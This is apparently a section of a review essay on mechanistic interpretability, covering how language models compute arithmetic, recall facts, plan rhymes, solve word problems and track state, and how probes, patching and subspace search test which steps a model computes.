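To test whether models use the helix, they replaced GPT-J's internal state for one of the numbers with a reconstruction made from the nine quantities. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the original state and 3.1 for a reconstruction from powers of the number. Removing the helix harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

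The computation in layers 14 to 18 is still partly unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the angle-addition formula inside the model, so its use there remains a hypothesis. Tiny networks can also combine circles by another method, which researchers named "Pizza". The helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix also fit less well for some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 and discarding the remainder.

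### Six months after August

Models also represent months and weekdays as circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. It does not move six places round a circle of twelve, as the circular representation might suggest.

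Researchers searched the network's internal state for the small parts that carry the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Replacing the starting month just before the layer 18 neurons changed the answer as expected nearly every time. Replacing it just after them succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, which suggests that those neurons had already combined the month with the number. However, a circular representation of the answer month appears only from about layer 22.

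Patching between tasks provided more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of Llama's state from "6 + 8 =" into a months question, the model answered February. They did the same with weekdays and hours, and in all three tasks the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, it did so about as often as it answers ordinary months questions correctly.

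In the other direction, they took the state from "six months after August" and put it into an addition problem with different numbers. Llama then answered 14. Across all the months questions, it gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers with an extra hundred, such as 114. It never answered with a month. The patched state also distinguished 3 from 15, although both stand for March, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. The agreement between the results in both directions would be hard to explain if the two tasks did not share a representation, although patching can put a network into states that it would never reach by itself.

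Many of Llama's mistakes in these experiments came after it had added correctly, when it had to convert the sum into a month. Llama answered every months question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those with a larger sum. For example, it gets twenty months after October wrong, where the sum is 10 + 20 = 30 and the answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues patched the state from wrongly answered questions like this one into an addition, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of interventions. Someone who assumed that the model counted through the calendar month by month would look for the mistake in the wrong place.

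In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, do most of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The model uses almost entirely the same neurons for the tasks with months, weekdays and hours, though not always all 28.

The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, none of which is 12, 7 or 24. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons in each group together represent the position of 22 on that group's circle. Two neurons with period 2 track whether the answer is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. This supports the idea that circles with short periods keep a model from confusing neighbouring numbers.

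Some of the 28 neurons multiply a signal that depends on the month by one that depends on the number to add. The angle-addition formula needs such products, which makes the Clock method more plausible, although in ordinary addition the neurons' signals mix both numbers. The study covers only one model and only forward-looking questions, and it doesn't establish how Llama turns 14 into February.

### Models that keep track of columns

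The open models described so far read a number such as 347 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the school method depends on separating the digits, so models that read one digit at a time may work differently. The way a model splits numbers also affects whether it forms circles. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch to add form circles when the answer takes up several tokens, which requires them to compute each token as the remainder of a sum after division by 1,000. Several strategies work when the answer is a single token, and the representation then depends on the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

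Small transformers trained only on addition come closest to the school method. Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez studied a one-layer model that writes its answer one digit at a time from the left. They found that it processes the digits in parallel streams. It computes the sum of each column without the carry, and also which columns produce a carry and which would only pass one on. A machine needs this same information to find carries in parallel. But the single layer couldn't follow a carry through several columns that each sum to 9, as in 445 + 555. Quirke and others later found circuits in deeper models that can do this and get almost every sum right.

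A model trained on general text can also keep track of columns, though less neatly. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a value from a network's internal state. While the model was writing a digit, the probes could recover the column's sum, the incoming carry, the correct digit and the digit the model was about to write, even when the last two differed.

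However, the model appears to hold the carry as a continuous quantity, which Wen and colleagues call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. In 36 + 59, the tens column has Φ = 15/10 = 1.5, so the carry is 1. Φ is exactly 1.0 in 35 + 55 and 0.9 in 34 + 55. When Φ is this close to a whole number, a slight error in the model's estimate of it may make the model carry when it shouldn't or fail to carry when it should. Wen and colleagues modelled the estimate as Φ plus random noise, and Qwen's errors did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number.

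A pupil who forgets to carry has no special reason to do so more often when a column adds up to 10 than when it adds up to 17, but a system that rounds a noisy estimate does. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found the same pattern in the mistakes of much larger models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. The models often carried when a column summed to 9 or failed to carry when it summed to 10, and made other carrying mistakes much less often.

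The models also added digits from columns that didn't line up. Claude Opus 4.1 tended to shift one number by three places. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits each. Misaligned columns and close carries together explain 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Bie and colleagues studied only the models' answers, which can't establish how the models computed them. Their data also fit a simpler description in which a model gets each close carry wrong with a fixed probability p, and so gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula gives the frequency of the errors, and Wen and colleagues' noisy estimate would be one cause of them.

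Even models that represent 347 as one token may process its digits separately. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) cites work by Baeumel and others, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in such models. The distinction between column methods and single-token methods is therefore not sharp.

### Multiplication

Bolton and colleagues tested whether the noisy-carry account extends to multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, from single digits up to three digits times four. For two-digit problems, the account fitted Qwen3.5-2B's errors worse than a flat line would. One likely reason is that multiplication adds several partial products, which produce much larger carries. In 99 × 99, the tens column carries 17, whereas the carry potential stays below 3 when a model adds three numbers.

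When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Random guessing would give about 44%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity. The wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so the model also got the approximate size right.

Number circles may explain the effect. Whether a digit is odd or even and its remainder when divided by 5 together determine the digit. If the correct digit is 4, a model that correctly finds an even digit but gets a remainder of 3 instead of 4 will write 8. Bolton and colleagues also suspect that the model tracks odd and even more reliably than the exact digit, but they have not yet examined its internal computations. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models (69.5% and 67.9%) and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, which got far fewer problems right.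 In the highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one instead, which looks more like a failed carry.

### Heuristics and circles as two descriptions

Kantamneni and Tegmark present the Clock as an algorithm and contrast it with the heuristics account. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as one part of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts overlap, though, because a neuron that follows a heuristic can also be part of a circular representation.

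The activity of a neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 could follow cos(360° × (s − 5)/10), where s is the sum, with low values cut off. This function peaks at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The neuron looks like a rule about last digits when studied alone, and like part of a circle of period 10 when studied together with neurons that peak at other digits. Similarly, a rule for a range, such as results between 150 and 180, can be part of a circle with a long period or depend on the straight-line component. Feucht and colleagues' neurons support both descriptions. One responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, which is clearly a heuristic, and the neurons in each group together compute a position on a circle.

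The Clock and bag-of-rules accounts both belong to Marr's middle level, which covers representations and algorithms, but describe it in different detail. They are not fully compatible. Anthropic's researchers found important features for numbers that begin with particular digits, which circles describe poorly. A perfect Clock would also work equally well for every pair of numbers, while a bag of rules can have gaps. GPT-J gets 80.5% of two-digit sums right and Llama 3.1 8B gets 98%, but either gaps or noise could cause the remaining errors. For sums of single-token numbers, the models most likely use one mechanism, built largely on circles, with some additional rules that have no simple geometry.

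On small sums, the evidence favours the internals view. Researchers identified intermediate values such as "ends in 5" and 14, changed them, and often predicted the new answer. The sceptics are right that these values don't form a single sequence and that the model's own account is no guide to them. Most of the experiments used short problems that the model already solved, in models much smaller than the best ones of 2026. They are therefore weaker evidence about how a frontier model handles a long calculation.

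## Recall, planning and word problems, and why networks work in parallel

Addition may be an unusual case. Schools teach one fixed method for it, and numbers have regularities, such as repeating last digits, that a network can use. Geography questions, poems, medical cases and word problems are less regular, so they are a better test of whether models in general compute steps that people can describe. Holders of the internals view expect researchers to find such steps in these tasks too, and sceptics doubt it.

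### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model could go straight from Dallas to Austin if its training text often mentioned them together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the features behind the answer and found both the two-step route and the direct one.

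On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with "say a capital" features to make Austin a more likely answer. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

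They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they replaced the Texas features in the original sentence with these, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain this, because the sentence still contained "Dallas" and only Claude's internal representation of the state had changed. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but the researchers had to inject the new features more strongly.

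Dallas features also connect directly to Austin features, so Austin gets support through this shortcut as well as through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways at work in almost every prompt they studied. A teacher's diagram with arrows from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin would therefore be correct but incomplete.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues describe how such shortcuts can arise in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" in the same training text, or guess the United States because it is a common answer. So they built a test set without questions of this kind.

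A model might also learn "capital of the state containing" as a single relation that takes Dallas directly to Austin. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models do this or first find the state and then its capital. The single relation saves a step but takes more memory, since it needs an entry for every city instead of one for every state.

When a model does take two steps in one forward pass, the steps follow the order of the layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) tracked the steps by reading the states of middle layers as if they were the model's final output. The intermediate value had formed by layer 5, and later layers appeared to take the second step.

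Because of this order, a model answering "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" needs to recall the mother in its lower layers and her boss in its higher ones. If the fact about her boss is stored only in the lower layers, the model can't use that fact for this question. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* found evidence that models must learn each fact twice to answer such questions without writing the intermediate step, but only once if they write it. A person can use a fact they know at any point in an argument, so a model may fail where a person wouldn't, even when it takes the expected steps.

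### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Claude was asked to continue a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic reports that its researchers expected Claude to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. They set out to show this, but found that Claude planned ahead.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which led to "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.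 In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had no effect at any other token.

Researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Claude may not always plan, or their tools may have missed the relevant features.

Three studies from 2026 looked for the same behaviour in open models and described their findings very differently. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They computed the average difference between a model's internal states for lines ending in one rhyme and for lines ending in another, then added this difference to the state at the end of a new line. This usually changed the rhyme. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar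 and colleagues call this kind of planning universal.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard, under which a plan must both cause the later word and shape the words before it to fit. They first tested sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Qwen3-14B usually chose correctly, and suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. The smallest models in the family always wrote "a". Models with 4 and 8 billion weights often failed too, but strengthening their features for the planned word made them much more likely to write "an".

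Rhymes gave weaker results. The Qwen models usually began the second line with little planning, detected that a rhyme was due only near the end of that line, and then retrieved the sound from the end of the first line. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme, but the words leading up to it did not make the new rhyme any more likely.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used a probe to read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. When they replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Gemma had copied the rhyme to the line break around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. The other two kept using the last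 word of the first line, although the line break held the same information.

These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Maar and colleagues intervened at either the last word or the line break, whichever had the larger effect. A model that looks back at "grab it" when it needs a rhyme would respond to such an intervention even if it hadn't chosen a word in advance. The studies do differ on whether earlier words prepare for the rhyme. When Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and asked the model to finish the second, it produced the right rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, so their models could get the rhyme from it regardless of the words in between, which may have hidden a weak effect.

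Some models therefore seem to choose a rhyme early, as many poets do, while others look it up late. Size alone doesn't determine which, since Llama-3.1-70B is larger than Gemma-3-27B. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard to learn because a model needs a separate mechanism for each kind of plan. In ordinary training on text, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it continues, so the mistake does little harm. They suggest that reinforcement learning, where a model must continue from its own words, may create more pressure to plan.

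### Diagnosis with some help from rules of thumb

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude a medical case. A woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When they asked which one other symptom to check for, Claude answered "visual disturbances". A doctor might reason that the signs suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that disturbed vision would help confirm it.

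Claude followed much the same steps. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for it became active, mostly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. These features then activated others for further symptoms of the condition, including vision problems. Features for an alternative diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disorders, were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude asked about decreased appetite, which fits those disorders.

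In a less orderly case, Claude was told about a 45-year-old man who had been getting more tired and breathless for a month and whose ankles swelled by evening. Claude asked about chest pain. The swelling and breathlessness activated its features for heart failure, as a doctor would expect. But features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also contributed to that question, even though none of the listed symptoms activated them much. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude was comparing the two diagnoses. Its written explanation listed acute coronary syndrome among the possible causes, as a textbook might, and gave no sign that the symptoms had affected the two sets of features differently.

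In these medical examples, the researchers found recognisable steps running in parallel with many heuristics, some medically sounder than others. An overseer who stopped looking after finding the preeclampsia step could miss a poor heuristic that determines the model's answer in the next case.

### Knowing what a word problem needs

Word problems test whether a model can both choose its steps and carry them out. Suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y. A good solution computes X and Y and leaves out E. People usually work out which values they need by going backwards from the question, often on paper.

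Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial problems of this kind, phrased as stories about schools, classrooms and backpacks. They kept the arithmetic easy by using only remainders after division by 23. The training solutions contained the necessary steps in a valid order, but no explanation of how to choose them. The models solved 99% of new problems like those in training and almost never wrote an unnecessary step. They also solved many problems that needed longer solutions than any in training.

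To find out how, Ye and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal states. Before a model wrote anything, a probe could detect whether the answer depended on a given quantity, with 94.7% to 99.9% accuracy on problems generated the same way as the training problems. The models had in effect already done the backward reasoning.

The models had also done work that a person would skip. Before the question appeared, probes could detect which quantities depended on which others, including those irrelevant to the question. The probes did about as well when the question came first, so the models weren't doing the extra work just because they didn't yet know the question. Ye and colleagues note that nothing in the training solutions required this extra knowledge.

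A probe shows only that information is present, so a model might not use what the probe finds, as happened with the rhymes in Llama-3.1-70B. The models' mistakes provide some further evidence about whether they use it. When a model wrote an unnecessary step, the probe had already classed the quantity in that step as necessary in half to five-sixths of cases, depending on the test. Many of the extra steps therefore seem to come from a bad plan rather than a slip during writing. However, Ye and colleagues did not test whether changing the plan inside the model would change the solution.

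They also found that depth mattered more than size. A narrow 16-layer model solved harder problems than a wide 4-layer model twice its size. Tracing what an answer depends on takes several steps in a row, and extra width can't easily replace those steps.

Researchers have since studied larger models trained on ordinary text. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses patching to find where a model chooses its operations. The researchers give the model a problem along with a written solution to a shorter version that needs fewer steps. Normally the model should continue with the missing steps. They then overwrite its internal states with states from the shorter problem. If those states already contain a plan, the model should treat the solution as finished and give its answer. The paper uses this test to separate the planning stage from the later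 stage of producing the answer.

Choosing the steps in advance is different from calculating their results in advance. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-tested a claim by Kudo and others that models calculate the parts of an answer only while they write. Before the model began writing, a probe could guess one intermediate result 64% of the time, but by a rule the researchers had set beforehand, there was no evidence that the model had already computed it. In a small additional check of 40 trials, they replaced the model's whole state from layer 12 upwards, at one of two points before the writing, with the state from another problem. This never changed the intermediate result the model then wrote. The model copied out the relevant equation and calculated from that text.

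Together, these studies suggest that models can choose the steps for solving a word problem without writing, but calculate the values as they write. The written solution may therefore closely match the school method without showing how the model chose the steps.

### A board game played with local rules

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A person can follow a game from a list of moves by picturing the board and updating it after each move. Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers, learned to predict legal moves from such lists without seeing a board. Earlier researchers found that it represents the board internally.

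In 2024, researchers who examined how OthelloGPT computes the board found many independent rules, each covering a small area. They couldn't rule out that the model also had a single compact method, but their best guess was that it had only the rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later study, describes such rules in more detail. A rule might cover one square, one direction and one number of discs to flip before the line reaches a disc of the other colour. A human player learns one principle for trapping discs and applies it in every direction, whereas the model seems to have learned many of the cases separately.

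Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the original experiments to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the layout of the board, and their learned features were very similar. This makes it less likely that the internal board is peculiar to one network, but it doesn't show that all seven compute it with local rules.

The Othello model therefore computes the expected intermediate value, but in an unexpected way. One reason is that a game can last sixty moves, and a model with eight layers can't replay it in one forward pass at one move per layer.

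### Eight steps in three rounds

Computer scientists use a finite automaton to describe a process that remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Each new input moves it to another state:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here qₜ is the state after input t, σₜ is that input, and δ is the rule that gives the next state. Computing the states one at a time takes T steps for T inputs, because each state depends on the one before. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer can compute the same states with a depth that grows only in proportion to log T.

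The trick is to combine the swaps before working out where the ball ends up. Suppose a ball is under the left of three cups, and someone makes eight swaps: left-middle, middle-right, left-right, left-middle, middle-right, left-middle, middle-right, and middle-right again. A person watching the ball follows it in eight steps: to the middle, right, left, middle, and right, where it stays during the sixth swap, then to the middle and back to the right.

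A network can instead work out what each pair of swaps does to a ball in any position. It can handle all four pairs at once, because none depends on the others. It then combines the pairs into two groups of four, and those groups into the full sequence of eight.

| Round | Swaps combined | A ball on the left goes to | A ball in the middle goes to | A ball on the right goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
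| 1 | 1 and 2 | right | left | middle |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | right | left | middle |
| 1 | 5 and 6 | middle | right | left |
| 1 | 7 and 8 | left | middle | right |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | middle | right | left |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | middle | right | left |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | right | left | middle |

The last row gives the same answer, that a ball starting on the left ends on the right. Three rounds are enough for eight swaps because 2³ = 8, and ten are enough for 1,024. Carries can be found in parallel the same way, with each column as a rule that turns an incoming carry into an outgoing one. To give the ball's position after every swap, as in Liu and colleagues' theorem, a network needs more combinations in parallel but still only about log T rounds.

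The intermediate values in the table describe what groups of swaps would do to any ball. Nothing in the table corresponds to "the ball is on the right after five swaps", so a researcher who looked for the ball's successive positions might not find them, even in a network that always gave the right answer.

Using fewer layers requires wider ones, because the network has to track every possible starting state, not just the real one. In Liu and colleagues' construction, the width of one part of each layer grows with the square of the number of states. That width is trivial for three cups but would be hopelessly large for all possible Othello boards. The theorem therefore can't explain Othello-GPT directly, though it shows why a shallow network might avoid replaying a process step by step.

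Some automata have even shorter shortcuts. A network can tell whether a light is on after any number of switch presses by counting the presses in one operation and checking whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that networks can simulate a large class of automata with a depth that doesn't grow with T. The rest require depth that grows with T if the network is to stay a reasonable size, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

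Training may not find a shortcut even when one provably exists. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, with sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best model reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences, though training was unstable and these figures come from the best of 20 attempts. The models had far fewer layers than inputs, so they can't have taken the steps one by one, but the researchers don't claim that the models learned the exact methods in the proofs.

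*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) examined the methods of language models that had learned to follow objects through a series of rearrangements. Some models combined the rearrangements in groups, much as in the table. Others first used a heuristic to rule out some of the possible results. In the cup game, for example, an even number of swaps can only leave the three cups in their original order or rotate them all by one or two places, so the network can exclude half of the six possible orders before it follows any cup.

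The shortcuts in Liu and colleagues' models worked poorly on sequences unlike those in training. A model trained to say whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s did worse when 1s were rarer or more common than in training. It seems to have counted the 1s and then recalled which totals were odd, so it failed on totals it had rarely seen. A person who switches between "odd" and "even" at each 1 wouldn't have this problem, because they don't need the total. The models also did badly on longer sequences. When the researchers instead trained transformers to write down each state, with extra weight on recent text, the models learned the step-by-step method and kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

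Networks probably work in parallel for reasons besides depth, since the steps from Dallas to Austin fit in one forward pass, yet Claude also has a shortcut. Each layer adds its results to the same list of numbers, so several partial methods can support one answer. Training strengthens whatever improves the prediction, so a rough method can remain even when a better one exists.

### Why people divide tasks as they do

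In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) propose that people divide a task into steps that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the result much worse. For instance, someone going from work to the post office may plan a route through a familiar café even if it is slightly longer.

In their model, a subgoal's value is the negative of the sum of the route's length and the time spent planning it, averaged over the routes the planner might find. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and 8 units of planning, while the route through the café takes 12 steps and 2 units. The direct route scores −18 and the café route −14, so the café is a good subgoal. For someone with a map who can plan either route in 1 unit, the scores are −11 and −13, so the direct route is better.

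Correa and colleagues tested this with 806 people and 30 networks of eight connected places. The participants practised finding their way between places, then said which place they would visit on the way to a given goal. A model that accounts for the computation that planning requires fitted their choices better than two rival theories that ignore it. The simple rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes fitted even better. The researchers think people may use something like this rule instead of the full calculation because it takes less computation. Participants who more often chose no subgoal tended to have taken longer routes.

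The best way to divide a task also depends on how the planner searches. In a simulation, a subgoal halfway across a grid saved work for two planners that searched systematically, but added work for one that wandered at random, because it would often have reached the goal without passing through the middle.

Correa and colleagues studied human navigation, not neural networks, but their argument suggests why people and networks would divide tasks differently. The school method of column addition saves a pupil's attention and memory, because the pupil can work on one column at a time and has to remember only a carry. A network can easily look at every column at once, but it has a limited number of layers and would waste them by working through the columns in sequence.

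### When to expect a match

A model's computation is most likely to match the human breakdown when a task needs only a few successive steps and the intermediate value is useful elsewhere. A model that represents Texas can use the same features for questions about its governor, laws and borders. Memorising an answer for every city would take more memory and wouldn't help with a new question. Representing preeclampsia is similarly useful because it links many symptoms. Even then, the model is likely to use shortcuts alongside these steps, especially if the question and answer often appear together in training text.

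A model's computation is less likely to match the human breakdown when the process has more steps than the model has layers and the model must answer immediately. The model may then combine steps in parallel, use a collection of local rules, or fail. Such methods can look perfect on familiar inputs, so overseers need to test them on longer or unusual ones. A model that can write before it answers tends to write steps that people recognise.

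These cases favour the internals view, though less clearly than small sums do. Researchers found intermediate values that people can name, and in the Dallas, rhyme and diagnosis cases, when they changed those values, the answer changed to match. As with sums, a single chain of steps is rarely the whole explanation. The successes are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the cases show that models can compute steps we would recognise, but not how often they do.

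## How to test which steps a model computes

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the country that Lyon is in, and it answers "Paris". It may have first worked out that Lyon is in France, or it may have memorised an association between Lyon and Paris. Proponents of the internals view think researchers can find out which by changing the model's internal states and checking how the answer changes. Proponents of the bottleneck view think such methods aren't reliable enough yet, so overseers should keep reading what models write.

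### From a list of steps to a prediction

Both explanations predict the answer "Paris", but they predict different answers if someone changes the model's internal representation of the country to Japan. Only a model that uses the country to work out the capital should then answer "Tokyo".

To make such predictions, researchers write the proposed steps as a causal model, which is a set of variables (here the city, the country and the capital), each with a rule for computing it from the others. An intervention overrides one variable's rule with a fixed value and recomputes everything that depends on it. Researchers can also write a neural network as a causal model, with a variable for every neuron, and then test whether the small model of the proposed steps correctly summarises the large model of the network.

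The theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a foundation for this kind of research, answers with a condition:

τ(network after change i) = proposed steps after change ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's internal states into values such as "France", and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the proposed steps. The network follows the steps if the two sides agree for every change the researchers allow.

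A value such as the country rarely has neurons of its own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that takes two pairs of shapes and computes whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious steps are to compare the shapes in each pair and then compare the two results. Researchers couldn't find a separate group of neurons for each pair's result, but they found both results after rotating the internal state, which means describing it by weighted sums of neurons instead of single neurons. Such a weighted sum is called a direction, and several directions together make a subspace.

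Geiger and colleagues also give three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something, such as a country. The state must carry information about the country, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The third condition lets the steps explain mistakes. For example, a model that mistakes Lyon for a Japanese city should answer "Tokyo".

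### Probes

A model may have computed a value even if a probe can't find it. Aur Shalev Merin, an independent researcher, shows in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* that probes can miss even a digit copied from the question.

Merin took 77 maths word problems and chose one or two numbers in each. For every chosen number, Merin wrote ten copies of the problem that differed only in that number's last digit, so any difference between the model's internal states just before the answer had to come from that digit. A probe given only these differences identified the digit 79% to 88% of the time, on average, in three models, and at least 92% of the time in a fourth. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, was right 12% to 27% of the time. Training it on about 45,000 questions raised its best score to 52%, in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

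The digit is hard to find because it changes the state only slightly, while the state varies a lot from question to question along the same directions. So a failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent, unless the researchers have shown that the same kind of probe can find something they know is there.

A successful probe can mislead too. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about benches in a park and found that the benches' colour also left a trace just before the answer. If every word of the question leaves a trace, a probe for a computed value may be detecting only the inputs. A probe for "the total is above 10", for example, can be fairly accurate using just copies of the two numbers, since larger numbers make larger totals. So a positive result shows that the information is present in some form, but not that the model computed the value or will use it.

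### Patching

If patching changes the answer to the one the proposed steps predict, something in the replaced state affects the answer. It could be the proposed value, the original input, or the finished answer. Researchers narrow this down by choosing pairs of inputs carefully. For example, replacing the state for Lyon with the state for Marseille should leave the answer unchanged, because both cities are in France.

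A negative result is evidence only if the same method works somewhere else, and even then, later layers may have undone the change. Merin replaced the answer itself inside Ouro-1.4B, a looped model that runs its layers up to four times. A replacement after the first loop changed the written digit as intended in only 0.9% of cases, because the later loops restored the original. That result alone would have suggested that the model didn't use the answer, but when Merin repeated the replacement after each of the first three loops, it worked in 91% of cases.

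The result also depends on what researchers replace the original state with. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, had a small Qwen model choose between two capitals and selected 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The chosen neurons also mattered for reworded and new questions, which would usually count as further confirmation.

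But when Yavuz gave the same neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same whatever the question. The model needed these neurons to be active, but they showed no sign of carrying information specific to Paris. Ablation can therefore show that a model depends on a part without showing that the part carries out a step of the calculation.

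### Subspace search

Replacing a whole internal state replaces everything in it, including the country and the city's name. To test for one value, researchers look for a small subspace that holds it, usually with distributed alignment search. Feucht and colleagues used this method to find where Llama stores the starting month in questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

The search uses two prompts at a time. If Llama reads "two months after April" but gets its starting month from "six months after October", it should answer December. The new internal state is

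h = hₒ + R(Rᵀh꜀ − Rᵀhₒ)

where hₒ is the state for the original prompt, h꜀ is the state for the other prompt, and R contains the directions that define the subspace. Rᵀh꜀ and Rᵀhₒ measure how far each state extends along those directions. The formula swaps those measurements and leaves the rest of the original state alone.

For example, let hₒ = (5, 10) and h꜀ = (10, 5), and let R be the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The original state's component along R is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, and the other state's is 10. The difference is −1, so the new state is (5, 10) − (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, 9.2). Its component along R is 10, and its component at right angles to R is unchanged from the original state.

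Training adjusts R, but not the network, to make swaps produce the answers predicted by the proposed steps as often as possible. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new test pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. If 95 of 100 swaps of the starting month give the predicted month, the score is 95%.

A high score means that this part of the state can play the role of the proposed value on inputs like those tested, but doesn't guarantee that it does so in ordinary use. Critics of the method have pointed out that a swap might activate a pathway that is normally inactive. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts this objection and the defenders' reply that the explanation still lets people predict and control the model.

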